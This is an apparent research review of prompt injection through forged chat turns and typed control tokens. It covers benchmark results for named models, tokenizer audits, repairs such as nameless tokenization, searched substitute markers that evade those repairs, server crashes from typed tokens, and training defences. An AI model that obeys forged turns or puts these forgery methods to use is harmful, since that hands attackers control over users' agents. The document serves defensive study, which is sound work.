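| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

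Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7 per cent of the attacker's tasks when the forged user asked for them and 28.6 per cent when the real user did, a difference within the margin of error. Some of these tasks are obviously malicious, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger and deleting the email it came in, and a model may refuse them whoever asks. Opus 5 therefore seems to have resisted most injections because it was cautious about the tasks, with no sign that it could tell the forged user from the real one.

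Claude Opus 4.8 did distinguish between the real user and the forged one. It carried out 34.8 per cent of the tasks for the real user and 22.0 per cent for the forged one, or about a third fewer. Its successor did fewer of these tasks for the real user than Opus 4.8 did, but more for the forged one. The researchers drew a separate sample of tasks for each model, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the gap between 34.8 and 22.0 per cent is within one model.

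A model with a low ratio can still be unsafe. Sonnet 5 has nearly the same ratio as Opus 4.8, but it followed the forged turn in 43.2 per cent of cases because it was much more willing to do the tasks in general. The injection rate is a better guide to how many attacks will succeed, while the ratio is more useful for judging whether a model recognizes its user.

To reduce the effect of refusals, Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test with 24 tasks, each of which could serve as the user's task or the attacker's. In one, the assistant reads the latest email and adds a meeting to the calendar if the message names a time and place. Without an attack, every model made the right tool call more than 95 per cent of the time. With a forged turn, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did the attacker's task every time, and Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in more than 98 per cent of cases. Gemini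 3.1 Pro did it in 72.5 per cent, although on AgentDojo it had treated the forged user almost like the real one.

These results depend on the permissive assumption that the attacker can put any text into a tool result and the software passes it on without escaping it. Escaping means replacing characters that have a function in a data format, such as quotation marks and line breaks, with harmless codes. AgentDojo normally does this by writing tool results in a format called YAML. With that default, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6 per cent, but failed on Opus 5. With another common format, JSON, and with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratio was 82.6 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 83.6 per cent on Opus 5. Escaping therefore weakened the attack somewhat, but it is not a reliable defence on its own.

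Edelman and colleagues also say that the tokenizer splits any markers in a tool result, so the injections contain only look-alikes. Outsiders cannot verify this for closed models. The researchers had more control over the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, which they used in a different kind of test.

### "Who said what"

The AgentDojo injections imitate both a user's wording and the template's structure, so they can't show which one a model responds to. To separate the two, Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation, picked a few words that occurred only once in it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compared the models' scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

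For misleading content, they merged several consecutive messages from a real agent's conversation into one, with no markers between them. A user's request might then appear in the middle of a tool result, with only its wording to suggest that a user wrote it. For fake structure, they filled all the messages with random web text, so that the wording gave no clue to the speaker, and put look-alike markers and a false role name around part of a message.

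Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by misleading content but failed on fake structure. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content. Qwen3.5-27B got every question wrong in both conditions, including those with look-alikes of its own markers. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model was consistently following the false cue. Wording or structure alone can therefore cause role confusion, without any forged reserved ids.

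The differences between models are less certain. The researchers tried several styles of fake marker on each model and reported the most effective, but used only one method for misleading content, so a model's two error rates are not strictly comparable. The results also changed with the wording of the question. Models that were better at resisting one cue seemed to be worse at resisting the other, but the researchers warn that this pattern is probably weaker than it looks.

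### Why training does not select the correct rule

A model could avoid all of these errors by always reading the role name after the last genuine control token that opens a message. If $b$ is that control token and $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the speaker at position $i$ is

$$\text{role}(i) = x_{p+1}, \qquad p = \max\{\,j < i : x_j = b\,\}$$

An attacker who can't insert a genuine $b$ can't change the result, whatever else the message contains.

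Edelman and colleagues prove that a very small transformer can find the role of the preceding user or tool message in this way. It has two layers with one attention head each (an attention head is the part that lets a token collect information from earlier tokens). The first layer records for each token whether a message marker comes just before it. The second layer searches for the most recent role name that follows such a marker. It scores each position $j$ as follows and reads the role at the highest score:

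$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}})$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise. The two $s$ terms show whether a genuine marker or a look-alike comes just before it. The term $\kappa j$ gives later positions more weight, and $\beta$ is large enough that a role name after an accepted marker outweighs any other token. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to look-alikes. If $\eta$ is 0, the network follows the correct rule. If it is 1, the network accepts the latest role name after either kind of marker.

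In conversations without look-alike markers, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is always 0, so every value of $\eta$ gives exactly the same internal values and answers. Training on ordinary conversations therefore does not favor the correct rule over the gullible one.

With other settings, the same network can ignore structure and infer the role from the words. It adds up how much more typical each word is of users than of tools. This rule and the structure-based one fail on different attacks.

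| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Fake structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the wording | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Accept real and look-alike markers | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Accept only real markers | correct | correct | correct | correct |

The proof shows that a small network can implement the correct rule, but not which rule training will produce. To study this, the researchers trained two-layer models from scratch on artificial conversations in which user and tool messages drew words from different distributions. In the first stage, 90 per cent of the conversations had no separators, and the rest had look-alike markers with correct role names. The second stage, which simulated instruction tuning, used genuine control tokens. In the third stage, the researchers added tool messages with user words and user messages with tool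 words, and trained the models to respond according to the true role.

After the second stage, the models were almost perfect on ordinary conversations and resisted fake structure, but they failed on misleading content. Most of their attention went to the words near the end of the preceding message. After the third stage, they resisted misleading content but failed on fake structure. Their attention had moved to the role names, whether those names followed real markers or look-alikes. An attack that combined misleading content with fake structure worked after both stages, only slightly less often after the third. Models with three layers gave similar results.

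This may explain why current models can resist many known injections and still accept a forged user. A developer who trains a model against messages that merely sound like users may teach it to trust anything that looks like a template. When Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against one kind of forgery, it gained little or no protection against the other.

However, the toy experiment's setup made this outcome likely. In the first stage, look-alike markers always identified the speaker correctly, so the models learned to rely on them before they saw a control token. Real training text also contains chat logs with typed speaker labels, but nobody has measured how much they contribute to role confusion in large models.

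### Style alone or a mixture

The two papers disagree less than summaries of them suggest. Ye and colleagues call style the dominant cue to role, but they also count position and plain statements of who is speaking. Their experiment with 212 framings also used other models' chat headers, which Edelman and colleagues would class as fake structure. Edelman and colleagues describe Ye and colleagues as proposing that models infer roles from style alone, and Willison (2026) also took the main message to be that style counts for more than role tags.

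How much the real markers matter is still disputed. Ye and colleagues describe them as weak offsets to a dominant effect of style, and conclude that role boundaries don't exist in the model's internal representation. Their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion, since moving users' messages into a tool turn lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points, depending on the model. Behavioural evidence is harder to reconcile with their view. In the same-bytes experiment, identical text succeeded far more often on three of four model families when its markers had their reserved ids.

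Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, provide more evidence that real boundaries matter. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as to write the same name in two different styles of capitalization, and varied how the instructions were presented without changing their wording. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that obeyed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first in only 23 to 63 per cent. A model that relied on style alone should have made the same choice in both cases.

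They also tested the operator's instruction in two places: the real system or developer message, and a user message where it appeared as labelled text. When the instruction came last, the two gpt-oss models followed it in about 88 per cent of conflicts if it was in the real developer message, but in only 54 to 63 per cent if it was labelled user text. The words and their position were the same, so a difference of 25 points or more is too large to call the role a weak offset. Ye and colleagues studied the gpt-oss family most closely.

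This result also casts doubt on their explanation of why system instructions lose force. When they moved gpt-oss-20b's system message from the beginning of the input to position 100, its system score was only about 5 per cent, while unlabelled text near the beginning scored far higher. They concluded that early text gets the system's authority regardless of its markers. But Laddha and colleagues found that the same model followed a developer message about 20 points more often when it came after the competing instruction than before it. System and developer messages are different roles in gpt-oss, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but a high system score still seems to be a poor guide to which instruction the model will follow.

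Putting an operator's instruction in a real system or developer message does not always make models more likely to follow it. When the instruction came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed it over a competing instruction less often in the real message than as labelled user text, by 6 to 49 points. Part of the reason may be that the templates put the tool descriptions in the same message as the operator's instruction, which changes the surrounding text. The effect did not appear in output-format tasks, where the models had no task tools.

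The mixture of cues proposed by Edelman and colleagues fits these results better than a single dominant cue, mainly because the balance can differ between models. It is also harder to refute, since almost any pattern of errors is compatible with some mixture. However, their toy model predicts that training against misleading content will leave a model vulnerable to fake structure, which a purely stylistic account does not predict.

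Neither account covers every case in which a model obeys the wrong speaker. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models conflicting instructions in real system and user messages. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 per cent of the conflicts. They also tested each model with both instructions in the user's message. Moving the first instruction to the system message made Gemma 4 31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often.

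Before Llama-3.1-8B wrote its first token, a probe could predict with 97 per cent accuracy which of two conflicting instructions it would follow, compared with 80 per cent for a prediction from the type of conflict and the framing of the instructions alone. Edelman and colleagues cite this as a sign that models represent beliefs about the source of an instruction. But the probe predicted which instruction the model would follow, not who the model took the speaker to be. Llama-3.1-8B is also the model on which reserved ids made forged turns so much more effective in the same-bytes experiment. It seems to treat the markers as a strong sign that new instructions are coming, while giving the system no priority over the user. Teaching such a model to identify the speaker correctly would not be enough to make it follow the intended order of authority.

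## Tokenizer audits and repairs

Whoever runs the server can stop the tokenizer from turning a typed control marker into its reserved id. In the same-bytes experiment, this removed most of the attack's effect on three of the four model families. Models that identify the speaker partly by style will still accept some forgeries. In September 2026, two teams checked how many popular tokenizers turn typed markers into reserved ids, and each built a repair.

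### Two audits

Yang and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would load only by running code from the repository, which left 256. They ran test conversations through each model's template to find the control tokens it adds, then typed those tokens out as text in a user message. All 256 tokenizers converted the typed tokens into reserved ids, and 56.6 per cent still did so with the split_special_tokens option on.

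| Developer | Tokenizers | Still forgeable with the option on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7 |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2 |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0 |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0 |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0.0 |
| Others | 132 | 50.8 |

Zhan and colleagues collected 400 chat models from Hugging Face in order of downloads. Many of these share a tokenizer, so they grouped models whose tokenizers behave identically, which left 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, the option missed between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers, with a median of 4. Those 33 cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64 per cent. On four models the option also missed a role marker.

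The two rates differ partly because Yang and colleagues counted a marker only if the model's own template uses it, while Zhan and colleagues counted one only if it was absent from the test prompt until someone typed it. Zhan and colleagues call their total a lower bound because an attacker can also add another copy of a marker that the template already uses. Neither audit measures how many running services are exposed. A company may filter messages before they reach the tokenizer, and download counts only roughly indicate how much a model is used.

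### Why the option misses tool markers

A Hugging Face tokenizer searches text for the entries in its table of added tokens before it splits the rest into ordinary pieces. It gives every entry its reserved id, whether or not the entry is flagged as special, but the split_special_tokens option breaks up only the flagged entries. The markers this option misses most often are those that open and close tool calls, tool results and passages of reasoning. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, 56.2 per cent of models had at least one control token without the flag, almost exactly the share of models that the option failed to protect.

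Neither paper explains why developers leave the flag off. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, a page of the library's manual, suggests a likely reason. Software can drop special tokens when it converts a model's output back to text, but a program that has to find a tool call in that output needs the tokens that mark it. The manual describes the flag as mostly affecting how the tokenizer normalizes text, and another entry says that removing the flag only affects which tokens the software skips in the output. A developer who reads this has little reason to expect that the flag also determines what an attacker can forge.

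The option is still off by default in version 5.8.1 of the library. A program that turns it on has to apply it to the message text alone. Servers usually write out the template and the messages as one string, and applying the option to that whole string splits the template's genuine markers along with the forged ones. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, Ding and Xu estimated that about 0 per cent of open models use the protection and said that serving frameworks leave it off by default.

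By default, the encoding function in OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error if the input contains the spelling of a special token, according to a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. Developers can instead have it encode the spelling as ordinary text or accept it as a control token. The error prevents users from forging control tokens, but it also rejects innocent messages that quote a marker. A tokenizer in PyTorch's documentation, built on tiktoken, always encodes these spellings as ordinary text, then adds the start and end markers by ID. The serving program vLLM converts typed markers to reserved IDs, at least in version 0.11.0, which Zhan and colleagues tested.

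### Separate encoders for the template and the messages

Yang and colleagues call their repair nameless tokenization. A nameless token keeps its reserved id and its embedding vector, but the encoder that reads messages no longer knows any spelling for it. If $C$ is the set of reserved ids and $E$ is the encoder for messages, the aim is

$$E(t) \cap C = \emptyset \quad \text{for every string } t$$

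The usual tokenizer fails this test because one function encodes both the template, which has to contain control tokens, and the messages, which must not. The repair separates them in four steps:

1. The software copies the tokenizer, empties the copy's table of added tokens and removes its final stage, which Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* calls the post-processor and which adds start and end markers. The copy becomes the content encoder.
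2. It fills in the chat template with a placeholder where each message belongs.
3. It cuts the result at every control token the template wrote and puts the reserved ids there directly.
4. It puts the messages where the placeholders were and sends all the remaining text through the content encoder.

For the question "What is 2 + 2?" in the gpt-oss format, the software writes the ids 200006, 200008, 200007 and 200006 itself and passes the words "user" and "assistant" and the question through the content encoder. The software looks for cuts only in text the template wrote, so if the user adds the spelling of the end marker to the question, it makes no cut there. The content encoder then breaks the spelling into ordinary tokens, because the emptied table was the only link between that spelling and the id 200007.

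The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a list of forbidden strings. Yang and colleagues tested it with 16,415 altered spellings of control tokens. Standard tokenization still produced a reserved id for 27.3 per cent of them, compared with 5.1 per cent when split_special_tokens was on and none with nameless tokenization.

Emptying the table is enough only if the ordinary splitting procedure can't produce a reserved id, but five of Kimi-K2's tool markers have ids inside its base vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues, who built a very similar encoder, handle this case by forbidding those ids and using the shortest remaining encoding of the text. An encoding always remains because the vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes.

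They also warn against skipping the table by calling the splitting algorithm directly, because this skips other stages too. Called this way, the algorithm drops leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for an emoji, but its output looks correct for the control tokens that a developer would probably use to test it.

Mistral AI's tokenizer has treated typed markers as ordinary text since its second version, so the principle is not new. But when Yang and colleagues tested Ministral 3 8B with standard tokenization, typed markers reached the model as reserved ids. The protection presumably comes from Mistral's software and is lost when someone runs the model with a tokenizer in Hugging Face's format.

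The repairs don't seem to reduce performance on ordinary traffic. On prompts without attacks, nameless tokenization produced exactly the same ids as the standard method for all five models tested. Average accuracy was 88.9 per cent with nameless tokenization and 89.1 per cent with the standard method, a difference due to random variation between runs of gpt-oss-20b. The encoder built by Zhan and colleagues changed no tokens in 562 tool outputs from the two agent benchmarks. On 57 AgentDojo tasks without an attack, agents completed 69.0 per cent with the encoder and 64.9 per cent without it. That difference isn't statistically significant, and the test was too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about 14 points.

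### Stripping, masking and escaping

Many developers clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer. Stripping deletes every control token's spelling from a message, masking replaces each spelling with a neutral placeholder, and escaping replaces its characters with near-lookalikes. In the test with altered spellings, all three methods were as effective as nameless tokenization at keeping reserved ids out.

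However, they change what the user wrote. This matters to people who work with chat formats, such as an engineer who pastes a server log and asks why a turn ended early. To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about short blocks of text that contained the model's own markers. The model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or rewrite the block with the markers blacked out. The table gives the average accuracy across five models, in per cent.

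| Treatment | Copy | Name the first | Count | Black out | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Stripping | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Standard tokenization does badly because a model that tries to copy an end marker produces the id that ends its own turn. Nameless tokenization lets the model spell the marker out in ordinary tokens. Masking and escaping did slightly better on the blacking-out task, where the model doesn't need the marker's text. Because the questions are artificial, they show that cleaning destroys this kind of text but don't measure how often real users send it. The loss would hardly matter for a shop's customer service bot, but a coding assistant would run into it much sooner.

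### What the repair stops

The attack tests used the same five models. Each received a system message with a simple task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and a user message with the text to process. The researchers added an instruction to the end of that text telling the model to output a certain code. They counted an attack as successful if the code appeared in the reply. The instruction stood alone in the plain version and followed look-alike markers or a forged turn in the others. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

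| Attack | Standard | Stripping | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Look-alike markers | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

Nameless tokenization lowered the success rate of forged user turns only from 99.9 to 92.8 per cent. The text of the markers added about 30 percentage points to the attacker's success rate, and the reserved ids added about 7. Nearly all of those 7 points came from Ministral, where success fell from 100.0 to 67.2 per cent. The other four models followed the forged turn at least 98 per cent of the time even without reserved ids. With a differently worded instruction, nameless tokenization did not help on average, as forged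 turns succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time before the repair and 92.0 per cent after.

Stripping offers little more protection than nameless tokenization against an attacker who can misspell the markers. These look-alikes pass through every treatment unchanged, and on Ministral they succeeded in about 77 per cent of cases. Stripping seems to do better against forged turns that use the exact markers, mostly because it cut the success rate on Ministral to 7.8 per cent.

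Forged system turns succeeded more often after the repair, rising from 46.9 to 68.0 per cent on average and from 25.7 to 90.9 per cent on Llama-3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues point out that after the repair the same text stays inside the user's live message. This may help because the attack puts its instruction in a system turn and then opens an empty user turn. With reserved ids, the model has that empty message to answer, whereas without them the instruction comes near the end of a real user message.

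The clearest apparent success, a fall in obedience to forged tool results from 33.1 to 7.4 per cent, comes from one model. Only two of the five templates have a tool role. Ministral almost never obeyed the forged tool result in either condition, while Qwen3.8-27B went from 66.2 to 14.5 per cent. Qwen also obeyed the plain instruction 89.9 per cent of the time, so an attacker would have had no reason to forge a tool result for it.

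### With a defensive system message

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a defensive sentence at the end of the system message, telling the model to treat the user message as data to process and to ignore any instructions in it. The rates are again in per cent.

| Model | Plain instruction, standard | Forged user turn, standard | Forged user turn, nameless | Look-alike markers, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
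| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 36.1 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the defensive sentence stopped nearly all plain instructions but did nothing against a forged turn with reserved ids. Removing the ids cut the attack's success by about half on Llama and about three quarters on Ministral. Gemma was already fairly safe, and the defensive sentence had no effect on gpt-oss. On Qwen, the forged turn worked less often than the plain instruction. Removing the ids cut the success rate of forged tool results on Qwen from 53.4 to 0.7 per cent, but the plain instruction still worked 65.2 per cent of the time. Removing the ids is therefore most useful on models that follow a rule against obeying instructions in data until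 a marker seems to end the data.

### Why the same-bytes experiment found larger effects

The same-bytes experiment appears to conflict with these results on Llama-3.1 8B, the only model in both studies. Zhan and colleagues found that splitting the markers lowered the success rate of forged turns in tool output by about 58 points. Yang and colleagues found almost no change under the bare instruction, from 100.0 to 99.7. The format of the forged text probably doesn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' forged turn included a short assistant reply before the new user turn, but when Zhan and colleagues tried a similar text on Llama-3.1, the gap was still 54.6 points.

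The setting is a more likely explanation. In the bare test, the injected text is already in the user's message, which a model normally follows, so a forged user turn adds hardly any authority. In the same-bytes experiment, the text arrives in a tool result, which a model should treat as information, so a marker that appears to end the tool's turn can make a large difference. The defensive sentence makes the user's message more like a tool result, and adding it increased the effect of the reserved ids on Llama-3.1 to 48 points.

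The tasks also differ. Printing a short code is easy and harmless, so even a weak cue may be enough, and the rates in the bare test are close to the maximum. To call the attacker's tool, an agent has to abandon the user's task. The same-bytes results are therefore a better estimate of how much the repair would protect an agent, while the figures from Yang and colleagues are more realistic for an application that puts a document into the user's message with no further warning.

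The same reasoning helps show how much the tool markers that split_special_tokens misses matter. Zhan and colleagues used only those markers to build a forgery that closed the current tool result and opened a fake second one. Removing the reserved ids lowered its success by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested. With the ids in place, it succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system turn, as expected if the attacker gains little by moving from one tool result to another. This gap in split_special_tokens is common, but forged role markers are usually more dangerous, and the option covers most of them.

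### Attackers who look for substitutes

A tokenizer repair controls which ids a typed marker can become, but it does not change how the model responds to other text. Zhan and colleagues tested their own defence by attacking it with substitutes for the markers, including the kind that MetaBreak used to get past a filter. For each model, they tried between 115 and 133 substitutes on one set of cases, picked the best and ran it on held-out cases. The table gives success rates in per cent for direct-harm attacks. Its middle column shows the best of six simple substitutes chosen in advance.

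| Model | No defence | Defence, simple substitutes | Defence, searched substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

The defence removes up to 52 points against an attacker who doesn't search, but between 1.6 and 12.2 against one who does. The search requires many trial runs, which anyone can do in private by downloading an open-weight model, and the result carried over to new cases. Yang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who searches.

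The recommendation to make nameless tokenization the default is still reasonable. It adds almost no overhead, and it stops people from forging a perfect boundary by copying a marker from a public file. But the guarantee covers only token ids, so people can still forge turns with substitute markers. Getting the model to stop treating those substitutes as real markers requires changing the model itself, for instance by training.

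### Crashing the server

Typed control tokens can also crash the software that serves a model, without manipulating the model itself. Some reserved ids affect how this software processes a request. If one comes from a typed message, the software may look for data that the request never contained, and fail. Ding and Xu showed that one text message could crash vLLM and Ollama, and that two could crash NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. They also demonstrated failures on commercial platforms, including Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. One server often handles requests from hundreds of customers, so a single user may cut off service for many others.

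They found harm only to availability. They also built an automated tool to search for ways to read or change other users' conversations and found none, though they tested from the outside and think the question needs more work.

Their slides list the response to each report they made in July and August 2025.

| Response | Software or company |
|---|---|
| Fixed | vLLM, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft |
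| No response | SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face's TGI, Ollama |
| Not accepted as a vulnerability | MLX |
| Classed as users crashing only their own session | Meta |

CVE Program's *vLLM* (2026), the official entry for the vLLM bug, dates from 12 May 2026. It rates the severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. OSV's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the affected versions as 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0. The slides had already called the bug fixed in 2025, so there may have been an earlier, partial repair, and operators should use the version number to check whether they are affected.

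According to Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In vllm*, which credits Ding with the discovery, the problem affects only servers that accept raw text from users and run models that can process images. In some installations the crashed process stays down until someone restarts it by hand.

Ding and Xu recommend removing special tokens from user input. A separate encoder for messages should also prevent these crashes, because a typed marker would no longer produce the id that triggers them. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues tested this. Servers that accept token ids directly would still need to check that the data a request refers to is present.

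## Training models to tell roles apart and detecting when they fail

A server can stop people from typing genuine control tokens, but it can't stop them from typing text that the model treats in much the same way. Developers can also change the model by training it to rank its sources, training it on forged turns, or marking the role on every token. Or they can leave the model unchanged, monitor its internal representation of who is speaking, and raise an alarm when that representation is wrong.

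### Ranking the sources

Researchers call the ranking of roles the instruction hierarchy, after a 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues on training models to prioritize privileged instructions. Edelman and colleagues write that early language models had learned to follow instructions but not to choose between them, and that this training was the remedy.

StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to programs that process documents. It keeps the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to obey only the instruction. It also filters the separators out of the data before tokenization. This damages text that quotes the markers and misses misspelled markers, the same drawbacks that Yang and colleagues found with stripping. Its successor, SecAlign (2025), uses preference optimization, which trains the model to favour a reply that does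 the user's task over a reply to the same prompt that obeys the injection.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, explain why an instruction hierarchy is hard to train. A model may rank its sources correctly but still fail a test because it can't follow the instruction. Some conflicts are subtle, and a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. To avoid these problems, they built a reinforcement learning dataset and used it to train GPT-5-Mini, generating new attacks during training. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, with little loss of capability. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which announced the dataset, lists prompt injection among the problems that can arise when a model ranks its sources wrongly.

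*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains reasoning models to work out which instructions take priority before they answer. To build the dataset, the researchers took tasks whose answers a program can check and split each into a user's request and a constraint in the system message. They rewrote some requests to conflict with the constraint. During training, an added instruction prompts the model to think about how the two messages relate, and the model earns a reward if its answer passes the check.

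All of this helps only if the model correctly identifies who wrote each instruction. A model that mistakes a forged turn for the user's can rank its sources correctly and still follow the attacker's instructions. More reasoning may not help either, since in the same-bytes experiment forged turns made of ordinary tokens fooled Qwen3-8B more often when it reasoned first.

A model can also appear to distinguish roles while relying on other cues. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned models to distinguish system text from user text and found that they often relied on the type of task and on how close the text was to the start of the input. Both cues can work well on ordinary prompts, where the system message comes first. More varied training data weakened these shortcuts, but mostly meant patching them one at a time. Changing the position numbers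 that encode each token's place in the input worked better. Edelman and colleagues describe this change as adding gaps between messages to mark where each one begins and ends.

### Marking every token

A chat template normally states the role once, at the start of a message, and the model has to keep track of it from there. Role embeddings repeat the information at every token. If $e(x_i)$ is the embedding vector of token $x_i$ and $\rho(i)$ is the role of the message it belongs to, the model receives

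$$v_i = e(x_i) + u_{\rho(i)}$$

where $u$ is a vector with one version for each role. The server fills in $\rho(i)$ from its own records, so nobody can forge it by typing. If a tool result contains a fake user turn asking "What is 2 + 2?", every token of the question still has the tool's vector. The model must still learn to give this vector more weight than the text.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version instructional segment embeddings. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection* quotes their main result, an average gain in accuracy under attack of up to 15.75 per cent on one benchmark and 18.68 per cent on another.

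Panickssery and Ackerman tried role embeddings on Llama 3 in January 2025, fine-tuning the model on about 2,000 examples. They tested it on long invented dialogues, placed inside one user message, in which an assistant keeps misbehaving. The more examples of misbehavior a dialogue contains, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the starting point of this trend without making it less steep. Role embeddings did make it less steep, especially when the researchers added them at nearly every layer, but they also made the model slower to pick up harmless number patterns, where continuing the pattern is correct. The researchers mainly measured the probabilities of prepared replies, which don't give an attack success rate.

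The dialogues in that test used fake speaker labels, not Llama's own markers. Edelman and colleagues point out that none of the work on role embeddings or position gaps tested forged special tokens, and neither did a 2026 proposal by Su and colleagues to give each role a separate stream of tokens.

Yang and colleagues filled part of this gap with three published models that share a base model and differ only in how they separate instructions from data. One doesn't separate them, one uses segment embeddings, and one uses ASIDE (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026), which gives instructions and data different embeddings. The table shows percentages with the standard tokenizer and with nameless tokenization, which keeps typed markers from becoming reserved ids.

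| Test | None, standard | None, nameless | Segment, standard | Segment, nameless | ASIDE, standard | ASIDE, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Success of plain instruction | 7.4 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Success of look-alike markers | 74.0 | 74.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Success of forged user turn | 61.1 | 60.8 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
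| Success of forged system turn | 98.0 | 66.6 | 20.6 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ASIDE stopped practically every attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points. Segment embeddings lowered accuracy by only about one point and cut the success rate of look-alike markers from 74.0 to 5.4 per cent. However, plain injections succeeded about twice as often as on the model without separation, and forged user turns with genuine reserved ids still succeeded in 26.0 per cent of cases. A role signal on every token evidently doesn't always outweigh a control token.

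Yang and colleagues conclude that nameless tokenization adds nothing to this kind of training. That is true of ASIDE, but adding it to segment embeddings stopped nearly all forged user turns from working and tripled the success of forged system turns, so the combination is worth testing before use. It is unclear how much of ASIDE's lost accuracy comes from the method itself, since the test used only one model of each kind.

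### Training on forged turns

The most direct approach is to show the model forged turns and train it to respond correctly. This worked on Vicuna against the kinds of attack in its training data. Edelman and colleagues tested whether it carries over to other kinds, using their "Who said what" task. In this task, a model has to identify whether a few quoted words came from a tool result. Qwen3.5-27B had failed it completely.

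They fine-tuned two copies of the model, one on three kinds of misleading content and the other on four kinds of fake marker. They then tested both on new scenarios and new wordings of the question, using only kinds of injection that neither copy had seen, including imitations of Qwen's own markers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
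|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Other fake markers | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Each copy scored perfectly on the kind of attack it was trained against. The copy trained on fake markers also recognized imitations of Qwen's format, which had not been in its training data. But it got no better at resisting misleading content, and training on misleading content didn't help the other copy against imitations of Qwen's format. A developer who tests a model only on the kind of attack it was trained against could therefore see a perfect score and miss the other weakness.

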